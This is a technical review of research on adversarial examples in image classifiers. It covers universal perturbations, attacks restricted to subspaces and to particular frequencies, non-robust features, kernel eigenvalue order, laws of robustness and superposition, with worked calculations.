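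Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, found what looks like the opposite. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 to distinguish one class from the rest, and varied how many labels they used for the rest. Networks trained with more labels were easier to fool, even when the team counted only attacks that crossed the boundary between the chosen class and the others. Cutting the labels from ten to six made little difference, but cutting them to four or two made the networks considerably more robust. The result held on average over 20 random orderings of the classes.

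The two findings probably differ because of the training. Qian and colleagues trained their networks on attacked pictures, which directly penalizes solutions that many small changes can defeat. Finer labels may then bring little benefit, while the network has to make extra boundaries robust, such as the one between cats and aeroplanes, that don't matter for the test. For networks trained on clean pictures, they report only ordinary accuracy, which rose slightly with more labels. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Li and colleagues', but it shows that a simpler task, meaning one with fewer output classes, can produce a more robust network. In Li and colleagues' work, "simple" describes how the network combines features.

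### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal proposed a way to prevent averaging without changing the labels. Their polynomial ReLU multiplies a neuron's usual response by the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights, raised to the power p − 1, so p = 1 gives ordinary ReLU. A neuron that points at one cluster centre keeps its full response there because the cosine is 1. A neuron that points at the average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them, so at p = 3 its response falls to 2% of the ReLU value.

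This reverses the result of the earlier calculation. In the same units, one neuron shared by K clusters now requires K to the power p/2, while separate neurons still require K, so separate neurons require fewer units when p is greater than 2. For 50 clusters and p = 3, sharing requires about 354 units and separating requires 50.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that training finds a nearly optimal robust classifier when p is greater than 2, without any attacked examples. Their proof follows how neurons that start with very small weights turn towards the cluster centres, instead of using the comparison above. It assumes tight clusters and squared error. They also prove that no classifier can reliably withstand a change of √2/2 times the length of the centres, which gives the 71 in the example above.

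In a simulation with 20 clusters, the polynomial ReLU with p = 3 came close to this limit. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier did not. The four-layer result suggests that the weakness isn't confined to two-layer networks, although the theorems cover only those. The simulated data were perpendicular clusters, and an activation function that works well on them may not suit photographs, whose classes aren't so neatly separated.

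Even when training heads towards the most robust solution, it may take far too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples. They prove that under gradient descent the decision boundary converges to the midpoint between the examples, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

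### Does robustness need a larger network?

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates robustness to the number of parameters. In the form given by *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), it applies to a model that fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as the input changes, p is the number of parameters, and ε measures how far the training error is below the noise level. The law ignores logarithmic factors. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so keeping the rate constant would take on the order of 154 million parameters. With 50,000 parameters, the bound on the rate would be about 55 times as high. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* proves versions of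 the law for mixtures of different kinds of data, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, prove a similar law for classifiers, using the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the Lipschitz constant. A classifier with about as many parameters as training examples must have a small average distance if it fits noisy labels, and a large distance requires around nd parameters. They note that d can stand for the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be much smaller than the number of pixel values.

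Parameter count alone doesn't capture how complex a network must be to be robust. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks need roughly one neuron per training example to fit noisy labels smoothly, however large their weights are. But he notes that three-layer networks can violate this law if their weights have no limit. The number of parameters needed also depends on how much robustness is required. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study the ratio of the perturbation radius a network must withstand to the separation between differently labelled examples. When this ratio is small, memorizing the examples robustly takes about as many parameters as memorizing them without robustness, and the number rises as the ratio grows.

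These laws describe what a network needs to be robust, but having enough parameters doesn't ensure that training will make it robust. In Frei and colleagues' 100-cluster problem, the labels contain no noise and 100 neurons are enough for a robust solution, yet the trained network is fragile at any width. Extra width can help on real images, however. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that inputs were farther from the decision boundary, on average, in wider trained networks.

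## Do adversarial perturbations lie along a few simple directions?

A few directions are enough to fool an image classifier on most pictures, but perturbations outside those directions can fool it too. Adversarial perturbations also have no typical frequency, since some classifiers are most sensitive to coarse patterns and others to fine ones. Frei and colleagues proved that training on clustered data produces a single direction that fools the network on nearly every input. Networks trained on photographs also have such directions.

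### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation that would change a network's answer on most ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm goes through a set of pictures and adds the current perturbation to each one. If the network still gives its original answer, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that changes the answer, adds it to the perturbation, and shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds a size limit. With a limit of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the resulting perturbations changed the answers of six networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of new pictures. The perturbation computed for one of them, VGG-19, also changed the answers of each of the other five on more than half of the pictures.

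They propose, as an explanation, that the decision boundary has similar orientations near different pictures. The shortest perturbation that fools a network on a picture is perpendicular to the boundary, so the team collected these vectors for many pictures and found the directions they had most in common. They then drew a random vector of length 2,000 (a typical picture has a length of about 50,000) from the subspace spanned by the top 100 directions. Adding it changed the network's answer on nearly 38% of new pictures. A random vector of the same length from the whole space changed the answer on only 10%, and the perturbation from their algorithm changed it on 85%.

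A rough calculation shows why the subspace makes such a difference. The team estimates that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most pictures, which is √d times the length of the shortest perturbation that works. With d around 150,000, the shortest one has a length of about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 moves the picture only about 2,000/√150,000, or 5, towards or away from the boundary. If the shortest perturbation lies within the 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector of the same length from that subspace moves the picture about 2,000/√100, or 200. This is more than the 50 needed to reach the boundary, although half the time the movement is away from it.

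The single perturbation used for every picture has a length of 2,000, about 40 times that of one tailored to a single picture. The small number of shared directions is less surprising when compared with a linear classifier. If a linear classifier has 1,000 classes, the vectors perpendicular to its boundaries are differences between 1,000 lists of weights, so they span at most 999 of the 150,000 dimensions.

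Universal perturbations still work on newer systems. *LAMP* (2026) used one to attack multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures, on tasks involving several pictures. The attack succeeded about 70% of the time against each of two defences. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still attributes such perturbations to the shared low-dimensional subspace.

### Which small subspaces work

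Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, ask when an attacker who can only move inputs within a subspace V will succeed. They consider a classifier with two classes and let C be the set of inputs it calls negative. The fooling rate of V is the share of positive inputs that some move of length ε or less within V would take into C:

$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)=\Pr\Big(\min_{v\in V,\;x+v\in C}\|v\|\le\varepsilon\;\Big|\;x\notin C\Big).$$

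This standard is easier to meet than the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for their random vectors, because the attacker can choose a different v for each input.

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and a distance m away, and let η be the direction of the classifier's gradient at that input, scaled to length 1. An attacker who can move freely needs a perturbation of length m. One who has to stay within V needs

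$$\frac{m}{\|\Pi_V\eta\|},$$

where Π_V η is the part of η that lies in V. If that part has length 0.5, the perturbation has to be twice as long. If η is perpendicular to V, no perturbation within V will reach the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues call V viable, with parameters α and δ, if this part has length at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the positive inputs.

A random subspace of k dimensions has an α of about √(k/d). For 100 dimensions out of 150,528, that is 0.026, so the perturbation has to be 39 times as long as the shortest one. A much better choice is the span of the k directions along which the gradients vary most from input to input. Let s be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions. The team proves that this subspace is viable for any α below √s, with

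$$\delta=\frac{1-s}{1-\alpha^2}.$$

If s is 0.9, for example, at least 87% of inputs have a gradient whose part in the subspace has length 0.5 or more.

For classifiers whose gradient changes smoothly, they turn this into a lower bound on the fooling rate. If ε is not too large, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs whose estimated distance to the boundary is at most αε/2, minus δ and minus the share of inputs where the gradient is weak. Their experiments used small networks and included a task of telling handwritten 0s from 8s. One eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate along its eigenvector rose quickly with ε.

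Attacks restricted to random subspaces can also succeed if the attacker may make larger changes. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* When they limited the length of the perturbation, success depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d), as the flat-boundary calculation predicts. When they limited the change to each pixel value, it depended almost entirely on εk/d, so an attacker who controls a tenth of the values needs a limit ten times as large to succeed as often. Success fell substantially only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions. The researchers regard this as evidence that networks behave like linear classifiers near each picture.

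Another of Dohmatob and colleagues' results shows that a universal perturbation need not involve a special direction at all. Suppose the positive inputs fill a ball of radius 1 evenly. In high dimensions nearly all of them lie close to the surface, so a small push in any direction takes most of them out. The share that leaves is at least

$$1-e^{-\varepsilon^2d/8},$$

which is about 98% for d = 3,072 and a push of 0.1. Photographs don't fill their decision regions evenly, however, and on ImageNet the shared directions worked far better than random ones.

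### Coarse patterns and fine ones

Directions can also be ordered by frequency. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a picture as a sum of cosine waves. They restricted perturbations to the lowest eighth of the frequencies horizontally and vertically, which left 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or 1/64. A gradient-based attack on the image network ResNet-50 succeeded on every picture both with and without this restriction. The restriction made the average squared change 2.5 times as large, so the perturbation was about 1.6 times as long. By Godfrey and colleagues' rule, a perturbation restricted to a random subspace of the same size would have to be eight times as long as an unrestricted one.

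If the boundary is roughly flat, these numbers imply that the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the dimensions contains about 40% of the gradient's squared length (1 divided by 2.5). Low frequencies are therefore much more useful than an average set of dimensions of the same size, but more than half of the squared length lies elsewhere. When the researchers kept only 588 dimensions, the attack still succeeded on 95.5% of pictures, and with 147 it succeeded on 56%.

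These results are for ImageNet, and other datasets differ. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) concludes that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. The team measured how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected a network's output, and also ran attacks restricted to one of 64 frequencies at a time. Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most vulnerable at high frequencies, while on ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet the effective perturbations had low to middle frequencies. The difference remained when the team shrank the ImageNet pictures, so image size does not explain it.

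The datasets also differ in which frequencies a network needs to classify unattacked images accurately. When the team removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Training on attacked images made networks sensitive to lower frequencies on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the sensitive frequencies were already fairly low. Someone who studied only CIFAR-10 might have concluded that attacks work through fine noise and that robust training stops networks from relying on it.

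Maiya and colleagues attribute these differences to the dataset alone, but they compared only ResNet and VGG networks, which are both convolutional. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation cause the errors in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies are particularly effective against transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a standard ImageNet model relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. That agrees with Maiya and colleagues, but the ImageNet model was a transformer, so its architecture may explain part of the difference.

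The frequency of a perturbation hardly mattered in a model that takes both pictures and text. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time and those restricted to high frequencies 82%, with the same limit on how much each pixel value could change. Networks may learn low-frequency functions first, but a function's frequency describes how rapidly its output varies with its input, while a picture's describes how rapidly pixel values vary across the image. An attacker therefore can't assume that low-frequency perturbations will work best.

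### How much of image space a class takes up

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks assign huge regions of image space to every class, which suggests that attacks are not limited to a few directions. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample from the "cat" manifold, they start with uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat", keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. The resulting images usually still look like noise.

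Strictly speaking, such a region always has as many dimensions as the image has numbers, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The team therefore measures how many directions the samples spread out in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. The second measure, two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) dimension, compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are nearly equal. This measure gives too low a value unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension, so for networks it is only a lower bound.

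| Images | Numbers per image | Participation ratio, network's region | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-sized, CLIP | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Full-sized rooms and scenes, CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The 2NN dimension for the standard CIFAR-10 network was at least 500, compared with about 20 for natural images. The paper's headline contrast of 3,060 with about 20 compares figures from two different measures. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, had regions just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

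The participation ratio of 3,060 mainly shows that the search barely had to change the noise images it started from. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 dimensions, and a million noise images, the size of the team's full sample, would have a ratio of about 3,063 without any network. For images of ImageNet size, the ratio would be about 131,000. The network still has a serious weakness, because almost any noise image is close to one that it confidently classifies as a cat. The team also started some searches from natural images, and the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them.

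An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), used a method that doesn't depend on noise. To reach the region a network classifies as "cat", for example, an optimizer started from a training picture of another class and could move only within a random flat subspace through that picture. Two flat subspaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space. So if a random subspace needs at least 50 dimensions to reach the "cat" region, that region behaves as if it had about 3,022 of the 3,072 dimensions. The estimate was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class. The optimizer could move any distance, so the perturbations it found were not necessarily small.

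### Eighteen networks and an ellipsoid

Salvatore and colleagues think that the size of these regions causes adversarial examples. To show how, they model a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in D-dimensional image space. The expected squared distance from a random image to its surface is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the image and the ellipsoid's centre have an average squared difference of 1/6. The second term is the distance by which the image overshoots the ellipsoid in the directions where it does have extent. With D = 3,072, the first term is 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. For the radii the team chose, the total falls from about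 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid fills out.

This model explains the trend but not why attacks succeed with such small perturbations. If an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, its perturbation has a squared length of at most 3, which in this model is usually too small to reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Real networks must have regions that lie closer to typical images than random ellipsoids do.

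The team tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most trained to resist attacks. Networks that classified more attacked pictures correctly had lower-dimensional regions, and the search had to move the noise further to reach them. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. In one that classified 71% of attacked pictures correctly, the deer, dog and horse regions had ratios of 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognizable as those animals. Most other samples looked like noise.

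These correlations are consistent with the explanation, but the two measurements are not independent. A search that has to move noise a long way towards a deer shape will show both a larger distance and a lower participation ratio. The experiment also compared existing networks without directly changing the dimension of any region, so the lower dimension may be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

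Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation. Their networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate on pictures with random noise, blur and other common distortions. Both findings could be right, because random distortions are a different test from attacks. But together they rule out the general claim that lower-dimensional regions make a network more reliable.

### Why a few directions can be enough

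The evidence for a few shared directions is compatible with the evidence for enormous regions. In a linear classifier with two classes, each class takes up half of the space and extends in every dimension, yet the shortest perturbation into the other class is always along the same line, perpendicular to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted the directions that lead into another class by the shortest route, while Salvatore and colleagues counted the directions in which the samples from a class vary. In the linear case, the first count is 1 and the second can be as large as the number of pixel values.

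A large region is easier to reach using only a few directions. If the "cat" region behaves as though it had 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, a random subspace of about a dozen dimensions will usually meet it somewhere, but the meeting point may be far from the original picture. Along the shared directions, by contrast, a fairly short perturbation reaches the boundary for many pictures.

There are also many such directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five nearly perpendicular universal perturbations for one network by processing the pictures in different orders. They then trained another network further on pictures altered by ten universal perturbations. After this training, a newly computed perturbation changed the network's answers on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7% before. When they repeated the whole procedure, the rate was 80.0%.

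How concentrated adversarial perturbations are depends on the network. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared an ordinary network with a compressible one, in which a few directions dominate the weight matrices. Attacks on the ordinary network spread over all 20 directions examined, while those on the compressible network concentrated on a few strong ones. Networks that are simpler in this sense seem to be vulnerable mainly along fewer directions.

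### Does limited search favour simple directions?

We might expect an attacker with little information to find simple perturbations first, and only stronger attackers to find complicated ones. Guo and colleagues' experiments with query-limited attacks provide a partial test. The attacker can submit a limited number of images and see the classifier's responses, but has no access to its gradients.

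One of their methods, the boundary attack, starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. It takes a random step, moves slightly closer to the original image, and keeps the result only if it is still misclassified. When the team restricted the random steps to low frequencies, the median number of queries needed to fool ResNet-50 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. A second method estimates the gradient from the classifier's scores on nearby images and aims for a particular wrong answer. The same restriction cut its median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

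The flat-boundary calculation suggests why this helps. If the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the dimensions contains 40% of the squared gradient, a random step there aligns with the gradient about √(0.4 × 64), or five, times as well as a random step in the whole space. A random subspace of the same size would give no better alignment than the whole space, because on average it contains only 1/64 of the squared gradient. Guo and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which restricting perturbations to high frequencies did not bring the same benefit.

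But the attacker had to restrict the search to low frequencies. Random pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so 63/64 of each unrestricted step lies outside the low-frequency block. Guo and colleagues say unrestricted searches end almost exclusively in high-frequency patterns. Their tests with defences support this. When the classifier compressed each picture as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, the unrestricted boundary attack made no progress in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version still worked.

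When the team fixed the range of frequencies in advance, attacks with a wider range improved rapidly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled, while those with a narrower range improved more slowly but eventually found small perturbations. The best range varied from image to image, so the final attack tried several ranges in parallel and repeatedly dropped the less successful half.

Knowing which simple directions work is therefore more useful when queries are limited, but these experiments give no evidence that limiting queries leads a search to those directions. When the attack had access to gradients, restricting it to low frequencies no longer helped, at least for finding the smallest perturbation, since the unrestricted attack found smaller ones. A more direct test would track the frequencies in an unrestricted attack's perturbations as the number of queries grows, but Guo and colleagues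 did not report this.

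## Are the features that attacks exploit the simple ones?

The answer depends on the measure of simplicity. Attacks mostly exploit features that are simple in the sense of being close to linear. But in very wide networks, these features tend to have smaller kernel eigenvalues than features that resist attack, so the networks learn them later. Some attacks don't exploit any useful feature.

### Useful features that a small change can flip

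Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. With a label y of +1 or −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker may make any allowed change δ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

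A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't penalize such features, because they help classify ordinary pictures. If networks rely on them, an attacked picture should contain real evidence for the wrong class, even though people can't see it.

To test this, the team altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a chosen target class, then gave it that class's label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

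| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with a target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Fixed targets are the stricter test because if every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will call normal dogs cats. With random targets, the alterations can leave faint traces of robust features that match the new label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures using only ten robust features. It got 23.5% of normal pictures right with random targets but only 6.8% with fixed ones. Traces of robust features may therefore explain part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, but Goh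 found no sign that they contribute to the 43.7% with fixed targets.

Ilyas and colleagues also modified the training images to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to attack, so the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

### Attacks that carry no useful features

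Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* with attacks for which the relabelling experiment fails. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more on the same CIFAR-10 task. Each step of his attack pushed the picture towards the wrong class for the target network and towards the correct class for the other ten. This should cancel any change that makes networks in general more likely to predict the wrong class.

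The attack fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as an ordinary attack (99.6%). But it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own attacks, the new network got 2.5% of normal pictures right, compared with 23.7% for ordinary attacks. It had learned the pictures' visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of normal pictures the shifted label.

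In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that such attacks exist and say they never meant to rule them out. They claim that fixing a network's bugs would not end adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's attacks fit a pattern in their own data, where a new network learns more from attacks that transfer better between networks. Both sides' results are compatible, and ordinary attacks seem to exploit useful features at least partly, since Nakkiran had to add a term to the attack to avoid those features.

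Nakkiran's second example, which is more relevant to simplicity, uses pictures that are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel and 10% of the labels flipped. The average brightness separates the two colours, and a linear classifier that uses it can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 that he trained on 10,000 of these pictures was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the flipped ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse its answer on almost every test picture. The network learned the simple rule first, and became vulnerable to small changes only when it added the complicated exceptions needed to fit the flipped labels.

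### Robust features at the top of the spectrum

Linear features show why something learned early might also resist attack. Take a direction of length 1 in image space and let σ be the standard deviation of the pictures along it. Scaling the feature to have variance 1 means dividing by σ, so an attacker who moves the picture by a length ε changes the feature by up to ε/σ. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that the feature's usefulness under attack is

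$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose two features both have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, one with σ = 10 and the other with σ = 1. Changing the input by a length of 0.5 can lower the first correlation to 0.25 and the second to −0.2, so only the second feature now predicts the wrong class. In a linear model, the kernel eigenvalues are proportional to σ², so gradient descent also learns the first feature 100 times as fast.

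Goh examined the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. The high-frequency directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction was clearly useful but fragile. He could make a useful but fragile feature by adding up many weak, fragile directions. The combined feature is still linear, but it uses the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, did the same kind of analysis for very wide non-linear networks. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which sets the order of learning in such networks, also makes it possible to split the trained network's prediction into one part for each eigenvector:

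$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\,k(x)^{\top}v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y.$$

Here λᵢ and vᵢ are an eigenvalue and its eigenvector, Y is the list of training labels, and k(x) lists the kernel's similarity between x and each training picture. The parts add up to the full prediction, and each can also classify pictures on its own. Tsilivis and Kempe measured each part's accuracy on new pictures, both unaltered and after a one-step attack aimed at that part alone.

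The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and planes. Some were recognizable when the researchers plotted how they responded to each pixel. The fourth seemed to represent a picture's dominant colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. The top features were also fairly consistent across seven kernels, each corresponding to a different architecture. Many features with smaller eigenvalues predicted the label well but failed under attack, and these looked like random noise. A wide network therefore fits robust features first, and becomes more accurate but less robust as it fits the fragile ones later.

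This counts against the idea that attacks exploit the simple features, at least if "simple" means having a large eigenvalue. But the fragile features don't rank very low by eigenvalue. Many were among the first 100, and the kernel for cars and planes has 10,000 eigenvectors. "Robust" is also a weak standard here, since a feature meets it unless the attack reduces its accuracy to about zero. This may help explain why Tsilivis and Kempe could not make a robust classifier by keeping only the robust features. Whenever they kept enough of them for reasonable accuracy, the classifier became fragile again.

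### Does the order hold outside the kernel regime?

Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks with a low learning rate. Attacks calculated from the kernel, without access to the trained weights, lowered these networks' accuracy about as much as attacks calculated from the networks themselves. The kernel of an ordinary deep network changes during training, so the result might not carry over.

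There is some evidence that it does. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, prove that features with large variation, aligned with the true signal, are learned early and are more robust. The proof covers models that are linear in a fixed set of features, including the NTK's. They then tested the idea on trained deep networks by editing only the last layer. For each direction u in the last hidden layer, they calculated the score

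$$\lambda\,(\beta_c^{\top}u)^2,$$

where λ is the variance along u and β_c is the list of output weights for class c. They kept the highest-scoring directions for each class and discarded the rest. This consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet, including in networks already trained to resist attacks. The score depends on the class weights as well as the variance, so the experiment does not test eigenvalue order alone. It also doesn't show when the networks learned the discarded directions.

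Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel of a deep convolutional network as it trained on adversarial examples. The kernel's 20 largest eigenvalues came to hold more of its weight than in ordinary training, as we would expect if the features with the largest eigenvalues were the robust ones. But they had shown that link only for fixed kernels, and here the top features changed substantially during training.

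Theory outside the kernel regime doesn't always give the same order. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses networks that learn their own features from data with both robust and non-robust features. In that model, non-robust features dominate ordinary training, and the trained network is accurate but vulnerable to attack. The outcome depends on which features the data make easy to learn, and these may not be the robust ones.

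Even in the kernel regime, robustness depends on the spectrum of the data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that sufficiently wide two-layer networks can be accurate on ordinary inputs but fragile under attack when the eigenvalues of high-dimensional data shrink slowly. Such data have many weak directions that an attacker can use. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the theory of robustness in this regime as limited.

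Frei and colleagues' clusters are an exception to the ordering. If every example sits exactly at its cluster's centre, the data vary only along the directions of the centres, so the vector that fools the network lies entirely within the directions of greatest variation.

### Why shortcuts can be at the top too

Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors better than the true labels did. A feature can be robust to small perturbations and still fail when the data change, so this result need not conflict with finding robust features among the top eigenvectors.

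Suppose a network tells water birds from land birds by how blue the background is. On a scale from 0 to 1, water backgrounds average 0.6 in the blue channel, land backgrounds average 0.3, and the network's threshold is 0.45. An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, can lower a water background only to 0.57, so the feature is robust. But the network misclassifies an unaltered photo of a duck on a lawn. The dominant-colour feature that Tsilivis and Kempe found could be this kind of shortcut.

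Testing with small perturbations therefore won't reveal most shortcuts of this sort, and training against such perturbations may leave the shortcuts in place. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, universal perturbations acted on the simple shortcut. Their networks relied on that shortcut almost exclusively, so an attacker had little else to exploit.

### More features than dimensions

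The kernel results describe which features are fragile. Superposition may explain why small changes to many features can have a large effect. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but at most 20 directions can be perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so if a 20-dimensional layer represents 100 features, some of their directions have to overlap. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at once, because the interference is then usually small and a threshold can remove it.

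For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, the typical overlap between two of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{100-20}{20\times 99}}\approx 0.2.$$

Suppose every overlap has this size, positive or negative, and that the network ignores any reading below 0.5. If three other features are fully active, their interference with a given target feature is typically about √3 × 0.2, or 0.35, so the network ignores it. An attacker instead changes each of the other 99 features by just 0.05, choosing up or down so that all the effects have the same sign. The reading of the target feature then rises by

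$$99\times 0.05\times 0.2\approx 1.$$

This is well above the threshold, although the attacker hasn't changed the target feature. The total change has a length of 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5. A change of the same length to the target feature alone would raise its reading by only 0.5. Without superposition, changing the other 99 features would not affect the target's reading.

### Testing superposition as a cause

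Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy network with the same dimensions, which compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions, varying how often features were active in the data from 10% to 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the network packed more of them into each dimension, and attacks one-tenth the length of the average input increased its error more. With an attack designed for this type of network, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability increases more than threefold as superposition forms.

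Making features rarer also changes the data, so Gorton and Lewis also tested whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. Training on attacked inputs reduced the number of features per dimension at a given rarity, and the average overlap between features was about twice as high in ordinary networks as in robust ones. The amount of superposition did not fully explain vulnerability, though. The robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted, and vulnerability dipped when the network stored features in opposite pairs.

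Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, where nobody knows the true features or can adjust superposition directly. As a proxy, they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. These reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately. Separately, they found that attacked pictures activated 1.1 times as many learned features as clean ones near the input, and 2 to 4 times as many after the third block. Gorton and Lewis know of no explanation for the better reconstruction other than reduced superposition. But activity that varies mainly along a few strong directions might also be easier to reconstruct, and Tsilivis and Kempe's concentrated kernels suggest that robust training could produce such activity.

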